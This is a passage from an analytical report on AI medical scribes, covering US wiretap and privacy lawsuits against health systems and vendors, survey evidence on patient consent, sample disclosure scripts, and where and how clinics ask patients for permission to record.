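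The choice of test could decide a case about a scribe. Suppose a vendor keeps audio for 30 days and has promised the clinic to use it only for the note. Under the extension approach, the vendor has a good defence if it keeps its promise. Under the capability approach, the patient would argue that the vendor holds the audio and could use it if the contract changed. Patients have a reasonable case for the capability test, because they can't see what a vendor does with their recordings. But almost any company that stores data for others could misuse it, so the test, taken literally, could make an ordinary storage company an eavesdropper. Courts will probably need to decide how much weight to give a binding contractual ban on other uses.

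### *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*

A company that analysed patients' phone calls has won a lawsuit brought under the federal Wiretap Act. Megan Lisota was a patient of Tru Family Dental, a chain of dental clinics. Heartland Dental did administrative work for the chain and supplied it with a phone system from RingCentral. RingCentral's software transcribed and summarised calls and analysed callers' tone, and Heartland also used it to spot missed chances to book appointments. Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral, alleging that nobody had told her about this.

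Lindsay Jenkins, a federal judge in northern Illinois, dismissed the suit in January 2026. In the opinion, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), the judge first rejected the companies' argument that Lisota had no injury to sue over, because eavesdropping closely resembles intrusion upon seclusion, a long-established privacy tort. This part of the decision will help other patients, since few of them could show that a recording cost them money.

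Lisota lost because the Act does not count it as interception when a company that provides electronic communication services uses its equipment in the ordinary course of its business. Courts disagree about how far this exception goes. Some require a connection between the interception and the company's ability to provide its service, while others accept anything that serves a legitimate business purpose. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Jenkins thought the exception applied on either reading. RingCentral was selling a phone system that transcribed and analysed calls, and it couldn't provide that without listening to them.

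Lisota objected that training AI on patients' calls had nothing to do with connecting them to a dentist. Judge Jenkins considered the training at least "incidental" to the service because it helped maintain and improve the service. The judge contrasted this with cases in which Google and Facebook had allegedly scanned messages to target advertising.

A problem with this reasoning is that a company can widen its own exception by making more listening part of the product. Lisota seems to have raised a similar objection later, arguing that the companies' position would "destroy any limiting principle". In the second decision, on July 24, 2026, Jenkins replied that the facts fell "well within" the limit that exists, as Busch quotes in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. The January dismissal had left Lisota free to try again, but this one ended the case in Jenkins's court. Becker's reported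 in *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* that the dismissal was with prejudice, so Lisota can't refile the claim.

The decision gives scribe vendors less protection than it may seem to. The exception covers only providers of communication services, and Lisota accepted that RingCentral was one. A doctor and patient sitting in the same room don't need a vendor's service to talk to each other. A vendor that also carried the call for a telehealth visit might have a stronger claim to the exception. Lisota sued only under federal law, so Jenkins did not consider any state's all-party rule.

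Jenkins also did not decide whether the vendor was a tool or a third party. When discussing whether RingCentral had publicised Lisota's information, the judge called the company "little more than a ministerial intermediary", comparable to a company that sends out letters for a client. But a page later, the judge accepted as plausible Lisota's description of RingCentral as an "unannounced listener". In a footnote, Jenkins observed that courts disagree about whether a technology company can be a party to the call, but did not resolve the question.

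For an ordinary clinic visit, the doctor's own consent is a simpler federal defence than the exception RingCentral used. Jenkins had trouble applying the consent rule because it was unclear whether Heartland or the dental clinic had answered Lisota's calls, but a doctor in the exam room is clearly taking part in the conversation.

### *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*

At least four lawsuits accuse US health systems of recording visits without proper consent. All of them involve Abridge, a Pittsburgh company that makes an AI scribe. Abridge supplies many large health systems, so its involvement in all these cases is not evidence that its product is worse than its competitors'. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of the health systems broke the law.

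The most detailed account comes from Jose Saucedo, a patient in San Diego. Heidi de Marco's report for the public broadcaster KPBS, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, covers a proposed class action, in which one or a few people seek to sue on behalf of many. Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025. Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp clinic that July and, according to the complaint, learned of the recording only when he read the notes afterwards.

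The notes allegedly contained statements that patients "were advised" about the recording and "consented", but Saucedo says neither happened. According to the complaint, when Saucedo contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and said the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion.

The complaint alleges that Abridge's software added the consent statements to charts automatically. If that is true, the problem goes well beyond Saucedo. Clinics usually rely on the chart to prove consent, but an entry that software adds to every recorded visit looks the same whether the clinician asked or forgot. It would therefore not prove that any patient agreed, including those who did.

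Sharp may still have a defence. The alleged apology acknowledged the recording but did not admit that nobody had asked Saucedo for consent. A clinician might remember asking, or Saucedo might have forgotten a brief question at the start of the visit. The audio could help settle this if the recording started before the conversation about consent and someone preserved it in time.

Saucedo's lawyers rely on the CMIA and on California's all-party rule, which they say Sharp broke by recording without everyone's consent, the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings*. They are asking for damages, corrections to patients' records and an order that Sharp stop using the tool without proper consent. Sharp said that it could not comment on pending litigation but that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities, according to ArcaMax.

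### What $5,000 per violation adds up to

The complaint refers to the $5,000 that California law allows for each violation, and it estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Counting one violation for each of 100,000 patients gives:

100,000 × $5,000 = $500,000,000

The complaint does not specify the amount of damages, and Sharp is very unlikely to pay half a billion dollars. The plaintiff's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded 100,000 patients, but recording violates section 632 only when someone has not consented, and some clinicians presumably asked for consent. If four-fifths of the patients had agreed, damages for the remaining 20,000 violations would be $100 million.

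A court would also have to certify the class, which means deciding that one case can resolve everyone's claims. Sharp could argue that it can't, because each claim depends on what the clinician said at that visit. Saucedo's lawyers could answer that Sharp had no working system for getting consent from anyone. Even if they won that argument, the parties might settle for a small fraction of the total, as companies and plaintiffs often do to avoid the risk of a trial.

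The $500 million is therefore a theoretical maximum, and only if each patient had one recorded visit. A patient whom Sharp recorded three times without consent could try to claim $15,000. The $500 million figure helps explain why these cases attract lawyers. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $5,000 from a hospital, but a class action combines thousands of such claims.

### *Washington v. Sutter Health*

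In a second California suit, *Washington v. Sutter Health* (2026), three patients allege that two health systems used Abridge to record them without clear notice or informed consent. Christina Washington and Dennis Gueretta received care from Sutter Health, and Rebecca Matulic from MemorialCare. The complaint, which the law firm Potter Handy filed in federal court in April, names both health systems as defendants but not Abridge.

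The complaint alleges that the health systems had no standard procedure for obtaining everyone's consent, did not require clinicians to follow a script, and had no reliable light or sound to show patients that a recording was under way. The plaintiffs claim violations of CIPA, the CMIA, California's unfair competition law and the Wiretap Act, as well as intrusion upon seclusion. They also want to represent other patients, including any who said no and were recorded anyway.

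The complaint gives much less detail about the plaintiffs' own visits than reports of Saucedo's suit do. It places the visits within the previous six months but does not describe what the clinicians said or how the patients found out about the recordings. Its statements about what Abridge did with the audio, including possible use for "model improvement", are made "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe them but have no direct knowledge. That is common at the start of a lawsuit, when the other side holds most of the evidence, but the plaintiffs will eventually need more evidence.

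The claim under the CMIA could have the widest effect on clinics. The plaintiffs say that Sutter and MemorialCare needed written authorisations stating which company would receive the information and why, what information was involved, how long the permission lasted and how to revoke it. On this view, a patient's spoken consent to the recording would satisfy section 632, but the clinic would still break the CMIA by sending the audio to Abridge. California clinics would therefore need a signed form before using a scribe, unless a court decided that the exception for administrative services covered the vendor.

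An earlier case against Sutter suggests another obstacle. In 2014 a California appeals court threw out a suit over a stolen computer that held the records of about four million patients, with claims of $1,000 per patient, or around $4 billion in total. The court held that the plaintiffs had to show that an unauthorised person had viewed the records, not just that Sutter had lost control of them. The new complaint alleges that people connected with Abridge could access the recordings, but not that anyone listened to them. The plaintiffs can argue that deliberately sending audio to a company differs from having a computer stolen. This seems a fair distinction, but a court may still ask whether anyone heard the recordings.

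The federal claim looks weaker. The plaintiffs stress that the patients did not consent, but the Wiretap Act requires only one participant's consent, and the health systems can argue that their doctors consented. The plaintiffs would probably have to show that the recordings were made for a criminal or tortious purpose.

Alston & Bird, a law firm that advises companies on privacy, thinks the suit may signal growing legal risk for health systems and that better consent processes could reduce that risk. The complaint supports the second point, because most of its claims would fail if the health systems could show that their clinicians had explained the recording and obtained everyone's agreement, although the claim about written authorisations would remain.

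### Suits in Pennsylvania and Ohio

Litigation has since spread beyond California. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in November on a new class action over the use of Abridge at Allegheny Health Network in Pittsburgh. The suit alleges that healthcare providers who use AI in this way violate Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, which requires all parties to consent to a recording.

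The network belongs to Highmark Health, which also owns a health insurer. When Abridge (2025) announced the partnership in August 2025, it described plans to use the scribe across the network and to use the conversation during the visit to speed up prior authorisation, the process by which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment. A patient who agreed to be recorded for the doctor's notes might not expect the conversation to be used in an insurance decision. However, the announcement is not evidence of what happened in any patient's visit.

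In February 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a suit against Penn Highlands Healthcare over tracking software on its website, because the plaintiffs had not described their own interactions with the site. Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026) quotes the judge's remark that such specifics separate an actual dispute from a "law-school hypothetical". Patients suing over a scribe in Pennsylvania would be wise to say when their visits took place and what staff told them, since a general description of how the software works may not be enough.

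The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio focuses more on what happened to the recordings afterwards. Van Alstin reported in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* on November 29, 2026 that the plaintiffs accuse the hospital of letting Abridge use families' conversations to improve its products. They say the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent to this and in some cases did not tell them about the AI training. The lead plaintiff, a parent of two children who received care there, including mental health care, says nobody mentioned the scribe at all.

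Dayton Children's "strongly" disputes the allegations and says it uses secure, HIPAA-compliant technology. The complaint alleges that the hospital had adopted Abridge in all its clinics by May 2025. A local television station reported around that time that about 25% of the hospital's clinicians were using ambient AI. Both could be true if every clinic had access to the scribe but most clinicians had not started using it. Van Alstin also writes that the case has "class-action status". Courts normally decide that much later in a case, so it is probably still a proposed class action.

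Ohio requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, which may explain the parents' emphasis on AI training. If the clinician's own agreement makes the recording lawful, the parents need to show that the hospital or Abridge did something wrong with the recording afterwards. *Lisota* could help the defence, because Jenkins treated training on customers' calls as part of providing the service. But that conclusion depended on RingCentral being a communications company, and a judge in Ohio does not have to follow a trial judge in Illinois.

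### Can patients get the recording?

In Washington State, Gail Renee Raphael asked the Clark County Superior Court to make The Vancouver Clinic hand over the audio of a telehealth visit, which the clinic did not want to release. An AI scribe called DAX had recorded the visit in the spring of 2026. The doctor discussed unsuccessful attempts to find a rheumatologist for Raphael and, at the end of the visit, withdrew as Raphael's doctor.

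In *Raphael v. Mantei*, the court ruled on August 7, 2026, that patients do not have a right to ambient AI recordings. Henry describes the ruling in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, written for the American Medical Association (AMA), which had filed a brief supporting the clinic's position. State law gives patients a right to see and copy their recorded health information, except information that a provider compiled and uses "solely" for certain purposes, including administrative ones.

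The court gave "administrative purpose" its ordinary meaning, the internal operation or use of an institution. The clinic and its doctors used the recording to help prepare the written record of the visit. The court considered that an internal use, so the exception applied and Raphael had no right to the recording under the state's records law.

The AMA and two Washington medical organisations had compared the scribe to dictation and handwritten notes. They argued that the audio is a temporary aid and that only the final note contains the doctor's professional judgement. The comparison is more convincing in this dispute, which was about what belongs in the medical record, than as a reason not to ask patients for consent. Even so, a dictated summary would not have helped Raphael much, because the recording contained the doctor's exact words on ending their relationship and a note might reduce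 those to a single line.

The word "solely" may cause disputes in later cases. A patient could argue that a recording no longer had only an administrative purpose if a vendor also used the audio to improve its software, or a clinic kept it to train new doctors. A patient could also argue that an accurate note is part of good care, so helping to write one is more than administration.

The ruling is narrower than the AMA's headline suggests. A trial court's decision binds the parties to the case. Other Washington judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it unless a higher court agrees, and other states have their own records laws. HIPAA gives patients a separate right to copies of records that providers use to make decisions about them. The AMA argued in its brief that recordings fall outside the medical record under federal law too, but a county court's reading of a Washington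 statute doesn't settle that question for the rest of the country.

*Raphael* also leaves open what patients can obtain once they sue over a recording. In discovery, the parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant evidence from each other, under different rules from those for an ordinary medical records request. The AMA wants to keep recordings out of discovery as well. If courts disagree, a patient in Saucedo's position could demand the audio to check whether anyone had asked for consent. When recordings are deleted about a month after the visit, the patient would have only a few weeks to read the notes, notice the entry and get a lawyer to demand that the clinic preserve the audio.

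## How much patients must be told

A clinic that asks every patient for permission to record must still decide how much to explain first. Asking "Can I record this for my notes?" takes a few seconds but doesn't tell the patient that a company will receive the audio. Reading the vendor's contract aloud would cover everything but take up the whole appointment.

### Which facts are material

Disclosure is adequate when it gives the patient the material facts in words they can follow. A fact is material if it could change a reasonable patient's decision. This test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 US case about a surgeon who did not tell a patient that a back operation could cause paralysis. Gerke and Simon quote the court's standard, which covers risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance to".

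Gerke and Simon doubt that this legal duty extends to scribes, but the test still helps a clinic choose what to tell patients, because it ranks facts by how much they matter to the patient. Some patients would change their answer if they learned that the vendor keeps the audio for a year, but few would if they learned which speech recognition model it uses.

The court's standard also takes account of what the doctor knows, or should know, about the patient's situation. In the New York survey by Lawrence and colleagues, 80 of 103 patients wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. This information may determine whether someone who has come about drug use agrees to be recorded, though it would be a distraction for someone with a sprained ankle.

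### What happened when patients learned more

Lawrence and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on how extra information affects agreement. They emailed 34 clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a large academic medical centre, who had taken part in an early pilot of the scribe. Eighteen agreed to let researchers watch them introduce the tool to patients and interview them straight afterwards. Thirteen of the 18 worked in internal medicine or primary care, and the group averaged almost 19 years in practice.

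The researchers surveyed the patients separately, through a consumer research app called Dscout. They looked for NYU Langone patients who said they had already had a visit with a scribe, and asked them about those visits and hypothetical situations.

The survey tested two sample consent scripts. The brief script gave basic information about the technology, and 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) agreed to it. The expanded script added details of the AI's features, data storage and corporate involvement, and agreement fell to 57 patients (55.3%). At least 27 of the patients who agreed to the brief script, nearly a third, did not agree to the expanded one.

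Something in the expanded script was material to those patients under the materiality test. The test excludes eccentric fears, and a hospital might argue that these patients were overreacting, since it already sends patient data to laboratories and billing companies. But a concern is hard to call eccentric when it changes the answers of so many people who were otherwise willing.

The expanded script added several kinds of detail at once, so it is unclear which of them lowered agreement. Other answers suggest that the company's involvement mattered. More than half (59.2%) did not want their data shared with the vendor, and one patient was "pretty uncomfortable with a for-profit AI company having access to my audio visits". Nearly everyone rated three facts as important or very important to their decision: how the clinic uses the audio (96.1%), where it sends the audio (96.1%) and who has access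 to it (98.1%).

Those ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because it is easy to call something important in a survey. People seldom bring up the vendor unprompted. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,514 Reddit posts from medical communities about the risks of healthcare AI. About 32% concerned human oversight, and at most 0.5% concerned sharing data with third parties. The posts cover all kinds of healthcare AI and many of their writers may be clinicians, so they aren't a sample of patients whose visits are recorded. Still, people can't ask about a company they have never heard of, which is a reason for the clinician to mention it first.

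The study has other limits. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to a script, and anyone who read the brief version first may have found the longer one alarming by contrast. All the participants spoke English, and more than four in five had graduated from college. People with less education might have found the expanded script harder to follow or more worrying. The most important limit is that patients were reacting to wording in a survey and did not have a doctor waiting for their answer.

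### Kaiser's refusal rate

Lawrence and colleagues cite a review by Tierney and colleagues, which found that fewer than 0.5% of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, refused a software scribe when Kaiser used standard signs or spoken explanations. According to Kaiser, 7,260 of its doctors in Northern California used a scribe in 2,576,627 visits between October 2023 and December 2024. Lawrence and colleagues call these visits "users", but one patient could account for several of them.

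It is not entirely clear what the patients had to do. AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* describes posters, a one-page handout and consent before each use. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* also describes clinicians seeking the patient's approval before recording. But Kaiser's account of the Northern California rollout mentions only informing patients. If some clinicians relied on a poster or a quick announcement, their patients were recorded unless they objected.

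*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a much smaller pilot study in palliative medicine, also found no refusals among the 21 patients whom two trainee doctors asked. A sample this small doesn't rule out a substantial refusal rate. If one patient in ten would normally refuse, 21 agreements in a row would still happen about 11% of the time (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11).

### What patients think after being recorded

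Patients in surveys are far more reluctant than Kaiser's refusal rate suggests. The largest survey, *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), drew responses from 2,202 patients at Stanford Health Care after visits with a scribe. Clinicians there had to tell patients about the recording, and patients could decline. When asked about a future visit with the same clinician, 73.6% wanted the scribe again, 18.9% did not, and the rest gave no answer.

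The Stanford researchers called the scribe a "secure recording AI tool" in their question, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Almost 60% of the respondents were 70 or older, so this survey covers the age group that was scarce in New York. The researchers did not know how many patients had received the survey, and they did not ask why some didn't want the scribe again.

Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, surveyed 1,893 patients at UC Davis Health in California in early 2024, before the health system introduced the technology. The patients read a short description of a phone-like tool that would listen and write notes for the doctor to review. The description did not mention a vendor or storage. About 48% expected the tool to improve visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make them worse. Of the 1,330 comments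 about concerns, 39% were about accuracy and 15% about privacy. Only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey, and they were older and more often white than the clinics' patients as a whole.

In the English fracture clinic survey by Kathiramalai and colleagues, 48.1% of the 54 patients who answered said they were likely to opt in to a scribe, and 24.1% said they were unlikely to. When asked what would make them more comfortable, patients most often chose assurances about data protection. But a fuller explanation won't please everyone, since 13 of the 54 said they would rather not be told about the scribe at all.

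Some studies measure patients' satisfaction with the visit rather than their willingness to be recorded. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (March 2026), 27 of 39 patients felt that their doctor had focused on them more, and 24 would recommend the tool for other doctors. A patient could give both answers without knowing where the audio went.

| Source | Group | Measure of reluctance | Share |
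|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, expanded script | 103 patients | Did not agree | 44.7% |
| Kathiramalai and colleagues | 54 patients | Unlikely to opt in | 24.1% |
| Leiserowitz and colleagues | 1,893 patients | Expected a worse visit | 19% |
| Shah and colleagues | 2,202 patients | Did not want the scribe again | 18.9% |
| Lawrence and colleagues, brief script | 103 patients | Did not agree | 18.4% |
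| Kaiser Permanente, survey after visits | 118 patients | Felt some discomfort | 8% |
| Kaiser's refusal rate | About 2.6 million visits | Refused | Under 0.5% |

The questions differ too much to average the answers. But in Kaiser's own survey, discomfort was at least 16 times as common as refusal, and the survey covered only patients who had gone ahead with the scribe.

### Why so few patients refuse

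Telling patients less explains at most part of Kaiser's lower refusal rate. With the expanded script, 44.7% of the New York patients did not agree, about 90 times Kaiser's refusal rate of 0.5%. But with the brief script, 18.4% did not agree, and Kaiser's patients probably learned no more than that from its signs and short explanations. Extra information could account for the rise from 18.4% to 44.7%, but something else must account for the difference between 18.4% and 0.5%.

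One reason is probably that survey answers are hypothetical, so a participant can say no without disappointing anyone or losing any benefit. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey experiment, warns that preferences in online experiments "might not match real-world behaviors". The New York sample seems to show this mismatch. All 103 patients reported an earlier visit with a scribe, and NYU Langone's policy was to get spoken consent each time. If clinicians followed the policy, all of them had agreed to a scribe before, including the 19 who turned down the brief script.

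The Stanford result is less hypothetical, because those patients had just experienced the scribe and were thinking about the same clinician. Nearly one in five would rather not repeat the experience, yet all of them had gone through with the recording. Pressure could explain this. One of the New York internists asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" But some patients may dislike the scribe only mildly and freely decide that it isn't worth discussing. Others may have been willing at first and then found mistakes in the note.

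Clinicians' choices about whom to ask may also keep refusals down. Some in New York relied on a "gut feeling" to pick out "the patients who won't like it", and some of the Toronto-area doctors interviewed by Huang and colleagues avoided introducing the scribe in certain visits. A refusal rate leaves out patients who were never asked.

The facts patients would be told may also differ between health systems. Kaiser says it does not keep the audio, so a fully informed patient there has less to object to than one whose recording stays with a vendor for months.

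A randomised trial in working clinics could separate most of these causes. Half the patients would hear a brief disclosure and half a full one. Within each half, some would answer the doctor directly and others would answer privately on a tablet, where the doctor would see only a yes or no. A separate group from the same clinics would read the full disclosure in a survey and say whether they would consent to recording.

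If patients agree mainly because they are told too little, fewer should agree after the full disclosure, whether or not they answer privately. If they agree mainly because they feel pressured, fewer should agree when they answer privately, even after the brief disclosure. If agreement to actual recording stays near 99% in every group while only about 55% of the survey group agrees, as in New York, the difference is probably due to the survey's hypothetical setting. Clinicians would have to log every patient they decided not to ask.

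Such a trial would need only about 280 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99% to 95% at the usual 5% significance level. KFF Health News reports that Kaiser provides scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians, so one large health system could recruit that many patients quickly.

### A disclosure of 100 words

Clinics can't wait for the trial before deciding what to tell patients, and existing recommendations agree on most of the content. Lawrence and colleagues summarise a 2025 commentary by Cohen, Ritzman and Cahill, who argue that generic disclosure is not enough and that patients should understand what ambient recording involves, how the clinic will use their data and that they can opt out. Cohen and colleagues add that a scribe may be inappropriate for some conversations, such as those about partner violence. Lawrence and colleagues would also tell patients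 about the vendor, the tool's limitations and any use in medical decisions.

Besides the short video they recommend, Gerke and Simon suggest that doctors explain how they check the notes. Clinics could also send patients a simple message about their right to correct the record, without making them feel responsible for catching errors. Gerke and Simon warn that a broad consent form meant to protect the hospital from wiretapping claims could make patients less trusting.

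The following 100-word script covers the material facts. Acme is an invented vendor, so each clinic would have to substitute its own vendor's name and practices.

> I'd like to record the audio of this visit so that AI software can draft my notes. An outside company, Acme, will receive the recording, turn it into text and delete both after 30 days. A few Acme employees can listen to the recording to fix faults, but the company can't use it to train its software. I'll check the draft for mistakes before it goes into your record. You can say no, or tell me to stop at any point, and you'll get the same care. Do you have any questions? May I start recording?

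The second and third sentences cover where the recording goes, who can access it and how it is used, which almost all the New York patients considered important. They are also the sentences a clinician is most likely to get wrong. Huang and colleagues found that many doctors struggled to answer questions about storage and access, so somebody at the clinic has to check the vendor's contract before writing the script. If Acme did train its software on recordings, the clinician would have to say so, ideally in a separate question about that use rather than a longer sentence.

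Exact facts are more useful to patients than reassurance. UC Davis Health (2025) told patients what its scribe could and couldn't do, chose a vendor that uses only servers in the United States, and has recordings deleted within 10 days. Patients can weigh that deadline against their own worries, which they can't do with a general statement such as "your data is secure".

Nabla's *Patient consent example*, a vendor's sample script, is slightly longer than this one, at about 110 words, and leaves more out. It begins with two sentences on how the software helps the doctor, and it explains that the tool will have access to the audio and won't save it. But it refers throughout to a "tool", so a patient might not realise that a company is involved, and it doesn't say that refusing won't affect care. It also promises that medical information will be "only shared with those you allow". That promise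 is too strong for a US clinic, since HIPAA permits some sharing without the patient's agreement.

The 100-word script leaves out the legal risk of discussing illegal activity because that risk depends on the state and the circumstances, and because a written note can also end up as evidence. A doctor who knows the conversation will turn to drug use should raise the risk separately or suggest leaving the recorder off.

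CTRC considers spoken consent sufficient in California if the clinician documents it, although the plaintiffs suing Sutter disagree about sending audio to a vendor. CTRC's suggested chart entry begins "AI scribe explained", which doesn't show what the patient was told. Naming the script version in the chart would fix that, provided the clinician used the script.

### Does a longer disclosure lower understanding?

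People remember only part of what they hear, and each added fact can make them forget another. Patients also seem to prefer short disclosures. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, participants compared ways of disclosing that AI had helped write a doctor's message and preferred the shortest, which mentioned only "the support of automated tools".

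But the participants were choosing a wording they liked, which doesn't show that they understood it better. The stakes were also lower, because a reader of an AI-drafted message already has the message, whereas a patient who hears only about "automated tools" may not know that a recording exists.

In the New York study, agreement fell after the expanded script, but the reported results don't include a test of what patients understood, so they don't show that longer disclosure confuses people. Some patients may have said no because they understood the arrangement better, and others because the unfamiliar details worried them.

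The objection is a good reason to keep the spoken part short. The 100-word script takes about 40 seconds to say. A clinic can leave out praise for the software and put further detail in a video or a page such as Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation FAQs*, which also covers cost and access to the notes. Huang and colleagues point out that electronic information provided before a visit has improved patients' understanding in clinical research, though patients may not read it, so the clinician still has to say the material facts aloud.

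Clinics could test their own scripts by asking a sample of patients after the visit who has the recording now and what would have happened if they had said no. The longer version is unnecessary if most patients can answer after hearing the brief one, but worth the extra half-minute if they can answer only after hearing the longer one.

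## Who asks, when, and what it costs the clinician

A clear script does little good if the patient hears it when saying no is awkward. Lawrence and colleagues reviewed public documents from healthcare organisations and found that clinicians most often got spoken agreement at the visit, with written consent forms the next most common method. The job therefore usually falls to the person patients find hardest to refuse, who also has little time for it.

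### Why it is hard to refuse a doctor

Consent is voluntary only if patients who refuse get the same care and nobody puts undue pressure on them to agree. A doctor can provide the same care and still make refusing unpleasant.

The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) includes Ligia Pacheco's account of such a visit. Pacheco is a psychiatric social worker for Kaiser in Southern California but was there as a patient. The doctor announced that the scribe would be on and did not ask permission. After a moment Pacheco refused, and the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable afterwards. Pacheco later changed doctors. This is Pacheco's recollection, and the doctor's may differ. Pacheco already knew about the software from work. A patient hearing of it for the first time would probably have found it harder to object.

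A patient asked for consent in the exam room has to answer in front of a doctor whose help they need, often within the next ten minutes. Refusing has an obvious drawback, because the doctor will have to type, while the risk to privacy is remote. A friendly doctor may be even harder to refuse, since people don't like to disappoint someone they like. One New York internist told Lawrence and colleagues that "power dynamics are not appropriate" at that moment, and that good consent takes a longer conversation than a visit allows.

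The reasons a doctor gives for recording also matter. "It lets me look at you instead of the screen" is about the patient's own care, so the patient can weigh it. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Kaiser's psychiatry service in Oakland, says patients often hear that the tool reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families. A patient who would rather not be recorded then has to weigh their privacy against the doctor's family time. Marcucci-Morris says this can feel coercive. That seems too strong, since nobody is threatening the patient, but the appeal does add guilt to the decision, and a clinic can easily leave it out of the script.

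### Four places to ask

A clinic can ask through its patient portal (the website or app where patients see their records), on a registration form, at the front desk or in the exam room. The ratings below are judgements informed by comments from the New York study, which did not measure them.

| Place | Pressure to agree | Chance of being understood | Staff time | Risk of being missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
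| Patient portal | Low, because the patient answers alone | Good for patients who read it, but nobody is there to answer questions | Very little after set-up | High |
| Registration form | Moderate, because signing can look like a condition of being seen | Poor, especially in a long form | Very little | Low for the signature, high for the content |
| Front desk | Moderate, with a queue behind | Depends on what the clerk knows | Some, for reception staff | Moderate, because the answer has to reach the doctor |
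| Exam room | High | Best, if the clinician knows the facts | Most, during the visit itself | Low, unless the clinician forgets |

Including the scribe in a general consent form takes the least work for the clinician, but it is the weakest way to get consent. *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* describes the University of Kansas Medical Center's policy of getting written consent for all technology used during visits. A signature on a form like that doesn't show that the patient noticed it covered the scribe, or would have agreed to the scribe if asked separately. The policy was legal because Kansas and Missouri do not require a patient's consent to recording. Lawrence and colleagues recommend keeping consent to a scribe separate from general treatment forms.

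Clinicians in New York disagreed about whether front-desk staff should ask for consent at check-in. Some favoured it because it would save the doctor's time. A patient in the survey also preferred it, because people would feel less pressure to say yes at the desk. But one internist worried that patients' answers would depend on their health literacy and background. A busy clerk is unlikely to explain what a vendor does with the audio.

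Another internist preferred to ask just before pressing the record button, because "otherwise it feels sneaky somehow". Asking then also has a practical advantage, because the patient knows what the visit is about and can see the phone. It is better for patients to hear about the scribe before they reach the exam room and give their final answer there.

### What the New York clinicians said about asking

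Clinicians complained most often about time. One internist, who felt they were counting every second, said that "a consent plus an explanation is a waste of time". A specialist objected to being involved in consent because it meant more work, but also said that consent is different when a doctor takes it than when a clerk does, which is a reason for doctors to stay involved. Other clinicians questioned why they needed consent for a tool they already used to write notes.

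Some patients became suspicious when asked. A physician reported that many say "go ahead" but others reply, "Why do you have to ask me about this?" A doctor with a ready answer can turn that question into a useful conversation. Many of the clinicians had no ready answer because they were unsure how the company stored or secured the data. They wanted to know more before using the tool with patients.

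They also worried about presenting the tool in a biased way. In the interviews, one internist, a poor typist, said of the scribe, "I need it. I welcome it", while another found it "a bit creepy" that the tool would capture everything in the room. A patient could get very different impressions of the tool from these two doctors. A fixed script would help, although tone of voice can still reveal which answer the doctor hopes for.

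Clinicians can't fix the lack of information. In the material that Lawrence and colleagues reviewed, vendors mostly left consent to the hospital. Hospitals mostly left it to clinicians. A patient who asks about storage is therefore asking someone who has probably never seen the contract.

### Patients whom nobody asks

The New York clinicians who decided whom to ask by "gut feeling" relied partly on what they knew about the patient and on their existing relationship.

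A doctor who neither asks about the scribe nor uses it doesn't violate the patient's consent, and not asking can be kind. Huang and colleagues spoke to a Toronto-area doctor who usually doesn't mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments if it's new to the patient, to avoid adding to the patient's stress.

The unfairness comes from guessing which patients would object. A doctor may assume that an 80-year-old will dislike the technology and never offer it, although the patient might have welcomed the extra attention. In Singapore, the doctors observed in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation with a scribe and 69.6% without one. Huang and colleagues add that patients whose doctors leave the scribe off may have less complete records. A doctor who asks only the patients likely to agree will ask many who defer to doctors,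 and their agreement is the least reliable evidence of what they want.

Language makes this worse. One New York internist said that three-quarters of their patients spoke Spanish, which the product did not support. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarises an emergency department study in which doctors used the scribe mostly in less urgent visits and in visits without an interpreter. The software's limits may explain much of this pattern, and a patient whose accent causes transcription errors may be better off without the scribe. Patients whom the doctor does not record also avoid the privacy risk.

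Fairness therefore requires clinics to treat patients in the same situation alike, not to record everyone. A written rule against recording visits about partner violence meets this requirement, and a manager can check whether staff follow it, which isn't possible when staff rely on gut feeling.

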